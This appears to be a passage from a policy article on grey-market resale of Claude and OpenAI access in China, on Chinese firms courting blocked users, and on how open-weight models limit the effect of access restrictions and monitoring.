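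Lawsuits against resellers are possible but slow. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Azure. Customers had used the service to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. One reseller, CloseAI, lists banned accounts as an ordinary business expense, so closing accounts alone is unlikely to put it out of business. Alibaba is easier to pressure because it has American investors, a New York stock listing and operations in the United States.

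### Where blocked users go

Chinese developers saw OpenAI's 2024 block as a chance to win customers. Baidu offered former OpenAI users 50 million free tokens, Alibaba's cloud offered 22 million, and Zhipu AI promised up to 150 million across two models and advertised a "special house-moving plan". Nobody has published a count of how many users switched.

Since then the alternatives have improved, and many of the best are *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone who runs one privately never has to pass an identity check, and no company can cut off their access or notice suspicious use. If an American developer turns away a possible attacker who then downloads a comparable model, the developer has prevented very little and can no longer monitor him.

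The resale market suggests that the switch to Chinese models is still far from complete. Thousands of people in China pay for Claude, and risk being cheated or spied on, when they could download a Chinese model for free. They evidently think Claude is better for some of their work, though resellers' discounts make the choice easier. As open models catch up, people will have less reason to choose Claude, and restricting access to it will have less effect.

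Access seemed to be getting harder in late 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that Chinese developers were under pressure from both the new chip rule and American companies' action against distillation. Because the two coincided, a slowdown in Chinese model development in 2027 would not show which had worked. Resale prices would be a better measure of the companies' efforts. If Claude still sells in Beijing for a fifth of its official price in summer 2027, the companies' checks will have made little difference.
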